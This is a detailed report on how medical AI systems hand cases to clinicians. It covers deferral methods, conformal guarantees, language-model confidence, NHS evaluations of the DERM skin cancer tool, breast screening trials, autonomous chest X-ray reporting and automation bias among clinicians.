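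CoDoC applied a similar idea to existing medical AI. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced it as a way to judge when an AI is more accurate than a clinician "in a hypothetical medical setting". CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. From these it learns a range of scores where clinicians do better, and defers those cases to clinicians. A hospital could therefore add CoDoC to a commercial AI product without retraining the AI.

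On UK breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual arrangement, in which two readers assess each mammogram and a further step settles disagreements. The rate of misses was the same, and clinicians had 66% less work. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial systems tested, again with no more misses. These are strong results, but they rest on opinions clinicians had already recorded. In a live service, clinicians would see only the cases CoDoC deferred, which would have a different mix of disease, and perhaps would read them with a different level of attention.

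Later tests give reasons for caution about learned deferral. Wundram and Baumgartner compared seven systems, two of which used learned deferral, while the other five deferred when a measure of the AI's uncertainty crossed a threshold. Good deferral should make the AI more accurate on the cases it keeps. As the learned systems deferred more cases, their accuracy on the rest rose at first, but it began to fall at about 15% deferred in one system and about 40% in the other. Slight changes to the cost setting caused large changes in how many cases they deferred. One of them had mainly learned to defer images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner count this as a fault, though it would matter less on a pathway that sends every suspicious case to a clinician anyway.

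Three of the five uncertainty methods behaved as intended on ordinary images, but most of their uncertainty values bunched near zero, so a tiny change in the threshold could defer everything. The study covers one disease and only two learned methods, so it doesn't settle which approach is better, but it shows that a hospital should test how small changes in the settings affect the number of deferrals.

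*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral rules on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A conventional learned rule, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was 92.0% accurate. When the rule could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred.

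This suggests that a deferral rule should sometimes decide what the clinician sees as well as whether she sees the case. A rule based only on the condition did as well as one that also used the AI's output, so most of the benefit came from matching readers to conditions. A hospital could write those matches down in a short table. But the gain is surprisingly large for so few images, and the team had to treat the radiologists as one average reader because they had read different X-rays. Two larger datasets gave similar results, but the researchers simulated the AI-assisted readings in those. Accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, unlike the cost formula.

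### Several clinicians, with limits on their work

A rule that assigns cases only by accuracy will overload the most accurate reader. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) give the example of a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day when he read 162 cases, about three times the average. They also point out that radiologists on fixed salaries get no reward for the extra work their accuracy brings them.

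Their method sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each clinician and for the AI during training. An existing alternative adds a penalty during training when the AI's share strays from a target, but they found it hard to control. In one test on everyday photographs with a target of 20%, the AI decided no cases at a penalty weight of 1 and all of them at a weight of 50. Their own method also works with training data in which each expert has read only some of the images, as is normal in hospitals. It matched or beat earlier methods on chest X-rays, on colon tissue read by three pathologists, and on microscope images of mouse bone read by eight annotators.

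Fixed shares still don't account for clinicians tiring over the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. It adds each deferred case to a running total of the clinician's workload and uses that total to help decide whether to defer the next case. The system was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of AI coverage, on four sets of images that included the colon tissue and mouse bone.

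However, the tiredness in these tests was simulated. For the colon images, the researchers set the clinician's accuracy to rise to 90–100% early in a session and then fall towards 60–70%. They based the shape of the curve on psychological research, not on measurements of pathologists at work. Real evidence that reviewers get worse under load is more mixed in kind and needs separate treatment. The system also has the same awkward consequence as the cost formula, because late in a session it gives difficult cases to the AI to spare a tired clinician. Calling a colleague or scheduling a break would be better where a hospital can do so, but the system does not include those options.

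Another problem is that the available clinicians change from shift to shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and Mever, 2026) proposes a method that keeps learning as clinicians come and go and as their accuracy drifts. Its only feedback is whether the chosen reader was right, which is realistic because a hospital rarely finds out what the other readers would have said. But a rule that keeps changing is harder to audit. The hospital would have to record which version applied to each patient, and the safety case would have to cover versions that don't exist yet.

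### Conformal methods and what they guarantee

When suppliers say a deferral rule has a statistical guarantee, they usually mean that it uses conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of plausible answers. On the skin pathway, the set could be "benign", "cancer", both or neither. The service discharges a patient only if the set contains "benign" alone, and a clinician sees everyone else.

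To build the sets, the service takes patients whose diagnosis is known and calculates how badly the AI's score fitted each diagnosis. With 99 such patients and a 90% target, it sorts the results from best to worst fit and uses the 90th as a cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every answer that fits at least as well as the cut-off. If the new patients resemble the earlier ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. Researchers call this figure "marginal coverage", which is different from the share of cases the AI decides, also called coverage.

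The guarantee is an average over all patients, most of whom are healthy. At 5% prevalence, a system could meet a 90% target while leaving "cancer" out of the set for every patient who has it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the general limit in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. With a 90% target and prevalence π, the guarantee ensures only that the sets include the disease for a share 1 − 0.1 ÷ π of the patients who have it. That share is 56% at a prevalence of 22.8%, and zero at 10% or below.

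The researchers studied the problem in 123 people with lung cancer, using a model that predicted death within two years. Twenty-eight of the patients died in that time. The model was developed in a group with a different death rate, so they corrected its scores for prevalence, as a careful hospital might. The table gives averages over 200 random splits of the data, with a 90% target.

| Conformal rule | Patients sent for review | Patients who died whom the rule released without review |
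|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original scores | 100% | 0% |
| One cut-off, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cut-offs for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction more than halved the amount of reviewing, while the overall share of sets with the right answer fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. A manager who saw only those two figures would have approved the change. A second model released about 41% of the patients who died, with or without the correction. These results come from one small group of past patients, so the percentages won't carry over to other services, but the mechanism can occur wherever the disease is uncommon.

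Separate cut-offs protect patients with the disease, but they require enough confirmed cases. The method can't release anyone until it has at least nine confirmed cases for a 90% target, or 99 for a 99% target. At 5% prevalence, finding 99 cases means following up about 2,000 patients.

A valid guarantee can also be of little practical use. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the prediction sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended, but 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes, so the system would defer those cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that clinicians and regulators may easily overlook how much the guarantee depends on large calibration sets or repeated recalibration. A buyer should ask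 for the share of diseased patients the rule would release and the share of all patients it would defer, both measured in a population like the hospital's own.

### Language models and stated confidence

A deferral rule could use the confidence that a language model states in words or as a percentage. However, the model generates this statement as text, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing ensures that the stated confidence matches how often the answer is right.

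*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on brain MRI. Eight models that can read images classified each of 3,888 scan slices by whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Of the slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest came from healthy volunteers. The study then tried every possible confidence threshold, with the correct answers already known.

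On the patients' slices, no threshold brought the error rate among accepted answers down to 5% or less for any model. When an error rate of up to 10% was allowed, Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's for more than 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, missed more than half of the abnormal slices, although its stated confidence averaged 95%.

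Some models' confidence depended mainly on which answer they gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% confidence when it reported a tumour and about 90% when it did not, whether it was right or wrong. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the confidence scores but leaves the answers in the same order. For two models, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence kept more slices at a 20% error rate than any confidence threshold did.

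Testing only on healthy volunteers would have hidden how many abnormal slices InternVL2.5-8B missed. It met the 5% target on the volunteers without deferring any slices, because it reported a tumour on only about 4% of them. In patients, it found only 42% of the abnormal slices. The limit on output length also affected how often the system deferred. Another model initially failed to finish its answer within the limit on a third of slices, and the system counted each of these as a deferral. After the limit was raised, it answered more than 99%.

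The test used single slices, while a radiologist would look through the whole scan. All eight models were openly available and, with at most 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A stronger model may do much better, but its supplier should have to show this with the same kind of test.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence. The method in *Just how sure are you?* (2026) led to fewer wrong recommendations on medical image questions, because the model abstained when its confidence was low. These questions were multiple-choice, which makes them easier to score than a free-text report. Simply giving a model the option to abstain may add little, because a model that is confidently wrong will probably still answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the models' confidence predicted whether they abstained,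 and that knowing whether an answer was correct did not improve the prediction.

Conformal methods can also control abstention, but buyers may misread the guarantee. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that these methods limit the chance that the system releases a wrong answer across all questions, including those it declines to answer, rather than the error rate among the answers it releases. If a system answers only 10% of cases and releases wrong answers in no more than 5% of all cases, half of its released answers could still be wrong.

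Free text poses a more basic problem, because the cost formula requires the probability of one particular event. An AI-drafted discharge letter may contain 30 statements, and the only dangerous one may be a drug dose. A 95% confidence score for the whole letter doesn't help the clinician find it. For free text, a content-based trigger, such as sending every change of medicine to a clinician, is probably more reliable than any confidence threshold.

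## Writing the handoff into a clinical pathway

A risk threshold works only for patients whose risk the AI can estimate. A blurred photograph may have no usable score, and a child's mole may get a confident score from software that nobody has tested on children. A specification therefore needs other triggers that each send the case to a clinician, however low the score. It also has to define what happens after the trigger, because the AI can hand off a case without anyone receiving it.

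### Triggers other than the risk score

The most common trigger is a patient or lesion outside the device's intended purpose. DERM is for adults with a suspicious lesion, according to Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use (For Patients)* (2026). NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), which describes how early NHS sites used DERM, lists many exclusions, including lesions that are ulcerated, already biopsied, too large for the lens, hidden by hair or a tattoo, under a nail, or on the palms, soles or genitals.

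Software can check a patient's age, but the person taking the photograph has to ask about earlier biopsies. That person also needs one clear rule. In the 2024 report, the main text allows up to three lesions per patient but a footnote excludes patients with more than two, so a nurse can't follow both when a patient has three.

NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM in the company's data. If the AI discharges 40% of the lesions it can assess, these exclusions mean it discharges only 30% of all referred lesions, and dermatologists need time for the other 70%.

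Poor images are also common. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that went through DERM at a hospital department in North West England. The photograph was unsuitable for the AI in 208 cases (17%). A specification should allow a fixed number of retakes, after which the case goes to a clinician.

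Some patients fall within a device's intended purpose but belong to a group on which the manufacturer has barely tested it. Skin Analytics, for example, advises caution with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest on the scale. A deferral trigger based on skin type works only if somebody records the type, so a blank field should also count as a trigger. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that skin type was missing for 44% of the sample in a study of DERM at two NHS trusts.

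An urgent finding may not appear in the photograph the AI assesses. If a patient mentions a new lump in her armpit on the same side as the mole, a cancer may already have spread, and the nurse needs a phone number to call that day.

Patients can also ask for a clinician, but they aren't really free to refuse the AI if they then have to start again with a new referral. At the early DERM sites, staff still photographed patients who declined the AI and sent the pictures to a dermatologist, so no one lost their appointment by refusing.

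The last trigger is a system fault, such as a missing result or a result attached to the wrong patient or mole. Mismatched results are harder to spot than missing ones. Dermatologists at one early site checked the patient's identity and the lesion's location in each AI report against the hospital record.

### Who, by when, with what, and what if nobody responds

A handoff needs a named role to receive it, with a deputy for holidays. "The dermatology team" is too vague, because each member can assume that a colleague has opened the case.

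The handoff needs a deadline too. NHS patients on the urgent cancer pathway should have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days of referral. Several handoffs may have to fit into that time. If a second reader disagrees with the AI, for example, a hospital dermatologist reviews the case again before anyone books a biopsy.

The receiving clinician should see the photographs, the patient's history, the GP's concern and the reason for the handoff. It is less clear whether they should also see the AI's diagnosis. Among 318 biopsied lesions in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, DERM's exact diagnosis was correct 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologist who saw the patient. DERM's figure is low partly because it is designed to output the most serious diagnosis that fits. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign", to limit automation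 bias. That seems sensible, because a precise label that is usually wrong is of little use to a dermatologist.

Finally, the specification must state what happens if nobody responds by the deadline. A missed deadline should never lead to a discharge. The software can keep the letter locked and pass the case to someone else. If there is still no response, staff can book a clinic appointment without waiting for a review.

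### A filled-in specification

The example below is for an invented hospital starting to use AI on the skin cancer pathway. The example's 0.2% threshold comes from the cost formula for a perfect reviewer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway with one to three lesions, none on the manufacturer's exclusion list |
| What the AI may decide | Nothing yet. Every discharge letter stays locked until a second reader agrees |
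| Deferral rule | Risk of 0.2% or above, or any other trigger below |
| Equipment | Software version 4.1 and the approved phone and lens. After any change, dermatologists review every case until the hospital has retested |
| Owner | Lead dermatologist, with the clinical safety officer |

| Trigger | Who receives the case | By when | What they see | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.2% or above | Duty dermatologist | 2 working days | Photographs, history, GP letter, broad AI category | Deputy on day 3, clinic appointment on day 5 |
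| Risk below 0.2% | Second reader | 2 working days | Photographs, history, GP letter | Letter stays locked, duty dermatologist on day 3 |
| Second reader disagrees | Duty dermatologist | 2 working days | As above, with the second reader's reason | Clinic appointment on day 3 |
| Excluded patient or lesion | Duty dermatologist (AI not used) | 2 working days | Photographs, history, reason for exclusion | Deputy on day 3, clinic appointment on day 5 |
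| Image unusable after one retake | Duty dermatologist | 2 working days | Both sets of photographs, history | Clinic appointment on day 3 |
| Skin type V or VI, or not recorded | Second reader, including after other patients move to autonomous use | 2 working days | Photographs, history, skin type | Letter stays locked, duty dermatologist on day 3 |
| Urgent sign | Duty dermatologist, by phone | Same day | Nurse's account, photographs | Nurse calls the on-call consultant after one hour |
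| Patient declines AI or asks for a clinician | Duty dermatologist | 2 working days | Photographs, history, no AI output | Deputy on day 3, clinic appointment on day 5 |
| No AI result, or details don't match | Duty dermatologist and system manager | 1 working day | Photographs, hospital record, fault message | System manager stops the AI and sends all waiting cases to dermatologists |

If a case meets several triggers, the earliest deadline applies. The hospital can test most of this before launch by sending dummy cases through each row, including one on the Friday before a bank holiday.

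The second reader's screen in this example doesn't show the AI's label, but if the queue contains only cases below the threshold, the reader will soon work out that the AI labelled them all benign. To hide the label properly, the hospital would have to mix in some suspicious cases, which would add reading time.

### How DERM hands cases over

DERM sorts lesions into seven groups: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease (a very early skin cancer), actinic keratosis (sun damage that occasionally becomes cancer), atypical mole, and benign. A hospital dermatologist reviews everything except the benign group. At the early NHS sites, cases labelled benign went to a second reader, a consultant dermatologist under contract to Skin Analytics. If the second reader agreed, the patient went home. If the second reader disagreed, a hospital dermatologist decided.

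The manufacturer doesn't require that second read. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) allows clinics in some cases to use the outputs to issue instructions "without any review from a human clinician". The conditions come from the NHS instead. In its three-year recommendation of May 2025 (HTE24), NICE asks for regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin. NHS England also says hospitals should get informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's photographs.

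Removing the second read also changes who is liable for a mistake. Under the arrangements described in NHS England's 2024 report, contracted dermatologists carry their own insurance for their decisions, and the trust is liable for patients its own staff assess. Skin Analytics' insurance covers decisions the AI makes alone. A trust should read that policy before it removes the second read, since no dispute had tested the arrangement by 2024.

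The actinic keratosis group shows why each AI output needs its own destination. In the North West study, three patients with this label had cancer, including one with an invasive melanoma. The hospital saw them promptly because it sent the whole group to a clinic. Some trusts have separate pathways for actinic keratosis, and if a trust had put these patients on a slow one, the AI's label would have delayed care for the patient with melanoma.

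### What the second read found

Unity Insights and the University of Surrey evaluated DERM at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023, covering 9,649 patients. The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the evaluation, and NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises the results.

Second readers overturned 754 of the AI's proposed discharges, or 36%, which implies a total of about 2,100. Hospital dermatologists discharged 307 of the 754 patients anyway. The rest had seven cancers among them, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and very rarely spread.

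The second read found about one cancer for every 300 cases and sent hospital dermatologists about 108 extra cases for each cancer found. Second readers may have been cautious partly because they are personally accountable for a missed cancer, while the hospital bears the cost of an unnecessary referral.

Skin Analytics charges £17 for each second read, according to NICE, so at that price finding one cancer cost about £5,100 in reading fees. That would be cheap for finding a melanoma, but most people would probably value early detection of a small basal cell carcinoma at less than that.

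The North West study found a higher rate of cancer among benign labels than the evaluation's one in 300. Second readers reviewed 311 benign labels, sent 80 patients on and found four cancers (one squamous cell and three basal cell), or one in 78. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison. Allowing for chance, the evaluation's true rate could be anywhere from about one in 145 to one in 750, and the North West study's from one in 30 to one in 285. A hospital shouldn't assume that one in 300 will hold for its own patients.

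Seven cancers is best read as a minimum, and the AI's true miss rate may be higher than one in 300, because nobody biopsied the roughly 1,340 patients whose discharge the second reader confirmed. The evaluation found no sign of wrong discharges among them, but it only checked whether patients had come back within six months. That is too short for many skin cancers, and patients may also go to a different hospital. NHS England's 2024 report describes 24 lesions that were seen again an average of 16 months after an AI assessment and a dermatologist's discharge. Eleven were cancers, including a melanoma, though some may have become cancerous in the meantime. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes four more lesions that turned out to be cancer at a second visit, only one of which was seen again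 within six months.

### The case for dropping the second read

The financial case is modest. In hospital services, the evaluation estimated that DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In the community service, the estimate fell slightly, from £1.10 to £1.00. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* claims that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments. The £60,000 is plausible, since it equals about 3,500 second reads at £17 each.

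These estimates probably make autonomous use look better than it is, because the evaluators had little data on the harm from missed cancers, which a second read is mainly meant to catch. A separate analysis that did try to count health effects found slightly better results without the second read at all four sites, but the overall result was inconclusive.

Capacity is a stronger argument against the second read. The NHS is short of dermatologists, and the time they spend confirming benign moles is unavailable to patients with severe psoriasis or suspicious lesions. A second read that finds one slow-growing cancer in 300 cases may not be the best use of that time. But this argument holds only if the hospital uses the time for other patients, and NICE found it unclear whether DERM frees up dermatologists overall.

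The second read reassured staff and patients in the evaluation, and some staff would not have wanted to remove it at that stage. NICE reports that the healthcare professionals the evaluators interviewed accepted its eventual removal if the data supported it. Opinion was harsher in Leicestershire, where Walton and colleagues report that only 17% of consultants who answered a survey agreed that benign cases needed no dermatologist's review. The survey may over-represent critics, because its response rate is unknown.

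### What would count as local confidence

NHS England's published advice doesn't define the "local confidence in implementation practices" that a site needs before autonomous use, or name who decides. The phrase concerns how the hospital uses DERM, not how accurate DERM is, and Skin Analytics takes it to mean that staff can capture good images and apply the exclusions properly. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* suggests a second read for "an agreed number of interactions", which it doesn't specify, to learn whether the hospital can use DERM safely and how DERM would have changed decisions.

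The manufacturer's narrow interpretation is partly right, because one hospital can't learn much about accuracy from its own second reads. At one cancer per 300, even 2,000 second reads would find only about seven cancers, and most hospitals can't quickly collect a sample large enough to justify withdrawing the second read. Evidence on accuracy has to come mainly from data pooled across many sites. But a hospital can check for itself, within months, whether its photographs, exclusions and handoffs work.

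But the hospital still needs to check the pooled evidence against a suitable benchmark. NHS England's 2024 report proposes an NPV of 99% for ruling out melanoma, based on how well dermatologists do face to face. That target is too lenient without a separate one for sensitivity. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 lesions are melanomas, as in the report's data, and the AI labels 500 of them benign. An NPV of 99% would allow the AI to miss five of the 25 melanomas. DERM's NPV was 99.8%, which would mean one missed melanoma in the same example.

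A reasonable test of local confidence would set these conditions before the first patient:

- The share of unusable photographs is stable, and no worse than at comparable sites.
- A dermatologist's audit finds no excluded lesions among those the AI scored.
- Clinicians have opened every deferred case by its deadline, including over a holiday period.
- The hospital has investigated each cancer that the second read found, and knows whether the AI or the photography was at fault.
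- The clinical safety officer has revised the safety case for autonomous use, and someone who doesn't answer for the budget has approved the switch.
- The specification states what would bring the second read back, such as a new camera or software version.

The share of AI discharges that second readers overturn should not be a target. It was 26% in the North West study and 36% in the national evaluation, and NICE cites 40% to 50% at two other trusts. The figure depends on how cautious the readers are as well as on the AI, so a hospital could lower it just by telling readers to be less cautious. NICE suggests that the company track disagreement over time to check for automation bias, which is a better use of the figure.

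In *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas describe an NHS service that began autonomous use of AI in December 2024, after two years of working with an AI company. They report a sensitivity of 97.3% for skin cancer across 10,737 cases. Missed cancers come to light late, so early figures from autonomous services will tend to overstate their performance.

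The service still sends patients with darker skin to a consultant, as NICE and NHS England recommend for the full three years, until about May 2028. There is very little evidence for these patients. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 94 lesions on skin of types V and VI had a final diagnosis, and DERM referred the only three that were cancerous or precancerous. Even if its true sensitivity were as low as 37%, it would refer all three one time in 20. More recent company data also showed no missed cancers, but NICE considered the amount of data small.

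The extra review adds little work, since Skin Analytics' platform can send these patients to a clinician automatically and the company says they make up about 2% to 4% of the total. The three years may not settle the question, however, because skin cancer is rare in people with black or brown skin. If NICE faces much the same uncertainty in 2028, it would have to choose between keeping the review indefinitely and accepting weaker evidence for this group of patients.

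### Breast screening, where AI can remove one reader

Breast screening services can save clinicians' time in a less drastic way. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, so a service can use AI to eliminate one reading and still have a person look at each image.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the AI's score and, for higher-risk images, its marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that the AI group had 44% fewer readings than the double-reading group and more cancers detected (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

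Finding more cancers could mean finding more harmless ones. A more telling measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those the readers missed. In results published in The Lancet in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial showed what it was designed to show, that AI was not appreciably worse. The difference could easily be chance, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. It tested a single AI system in one region of Sweden, with fairly experienced radiologists.

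Germany's PRAIM study was larger, with about 460,000 women at 12 sites, but it wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI marked some as normal, and its "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again when they called an image normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2025 that radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled a similar share of women for more tests. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists spent about 43% less time on images the AI had marked normal, which saves work but could also mean they looked less carefully.

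Most specifications leave out the safety net, a handoff that returns a case to the clinician when the AI's assessment strongly contradicts the decision she has made. A skin service could use one to flag suspicious lesions when a dermatologist is about to discharge the patient.

The NHS's own trial, EDITH, is at an earlier stage. The government announced it in February 2025, with £11 million of funding and a plan to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. England screens women every three years, less often than Sweden, so a full count of interval cancers will take up to three years after the last woman is screened. Until then, MASAI is the best evidence for removing one reader, though it is not evidence for removing both.

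### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some European hospitals can already buy software that replaces the only human reader of some chest X-rays. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained a CE mark in 2022 for reporting X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. It defers all others to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues tested the software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and published the results in Radiology in 2023. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It reported 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal, so it would have correctly handled about 8% of all the X-rays on its own. Including the 10 abnormal X-rays it missed, it would have issued 130 "normal" reports, of which one in 13 was wrong. Most of these errors were not critical, and the error rate among "normal" reports would be lower at a hospital with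 a smaller share of abnormal X-rays.

Radiologists object that having software handle clearly normal X-rays saves little time, because those are the quickest to read. They also point out that a radiologist compares the image with earlier ones and considers why the doctor asked for it. A small shadow that is unimportant in one patient may be alarming in another who has just had treatment for cancer. If software handles the easy cases, the radiologist is left with a harder list and fewer normal images to compare against.

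Supporters reply that radiologists miss things too. In the Danish study, the radiologists' original reports identified only about 72% of abnormal X-rays. That figure is somewhat unfair to radiologists, who often leave out old or trivial findings on purpose, but even for critical findings their reports did worse than the software. Supporters also argue that where X-rays wait weeks for a report, a prompt automated report may be safer than a late human one.

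The reply about delay is the stronger of the two, but its strength depends on how long a hospital takes to report X-rays. Where reports take a day, leaving 8% of X-rays without a radiologist's reading brings very little benefit for the risk. Where they take weeks, a hospital could first use the same software to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. That would bring much of the benefit while a radiologist still reads every image.

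## What workload does to clinical review

A clinician who reads every image is a safeguard only if she notices when the AI is wrong. She may follow wrong advice, overlook what the AI did not flag, dismiss its alerts out of habit, or lose the skill to work without it. Researchers have found signs of all four problems, mostly in small studies. How far a heavy workload causes them is much less clear, because few studies varied the workload or even recorded it.

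### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

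| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary practice. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, and part of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a deployed tool. Still, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

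Doctors also make errors by following language models' recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

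Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but 20 hours of it did not fully protect the doctors. A short AI literacy course would probably protect doctors less against automation bias.

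A wrong AI estimate can change how a doctor manages a patient even when she reads the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on simulated breast imaging cases. When trainees put an image in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. A hospital that checks only whether its readers describe images correctly would miss these errors.

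Evidence from live care is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. So the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the trial included no planted errors for them to catch, and a doctor who accepts correct advice will often write the same note she would have written without it.

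A second read exists for the few patients whose images the AI gets wrong, and a low AI error rate does not show how well the reader performs on those images. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Gommers, a breast imaging researcher, considers wrong AI information a relatively low risk because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. That is a fair point about the average patient.

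### Missing what the AI did not flag

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assess 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, the readers assessed the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

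Cameras tracked the readers' eyes throughout. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That drop of about 6% is far smaller than the fall in sensitivity. Readers may still have looked at many of the cancers but judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. If so, software that makes a reader view the whole image before signing will not solve the problem.

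The readers did not simply copy the AI. On images of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI's help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it displayed three marks. The marks had scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

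The test was much harder than ordinary screening, with the AI wrong in 28 of 60 cases. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so something else could have caused the change between rounds. But a drop of 32 points is large, and it adds to the doubt about how many cancers a second reader on the skin cancer pathway would find among cases labelled benign.

Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more as disease becomes rarer among the cases they read. AI can make disease less rare among those cases by sorting out normal scans. In a screening population where 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the scans this way would raise the prevalence among the rest to at most 0.8%, a change Wolfe seemed to consider modest.

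The change is greater on the invented skin pathway. The dermatologist who reads the cases labelled suspicious sees a cancer in about one of every nine patients, while the second reader of the cases labelled benign sees one in every 286. People are most likely to miss what they are looking for when it is this rare.

### Dismissing alerts

Clinicians often overrode computer alerts long before the current generation of AI. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were surely right, because prescribing software often warns about trivial risks. The rates alone are therefore weak evidence that clinicians override alerts out of habit.

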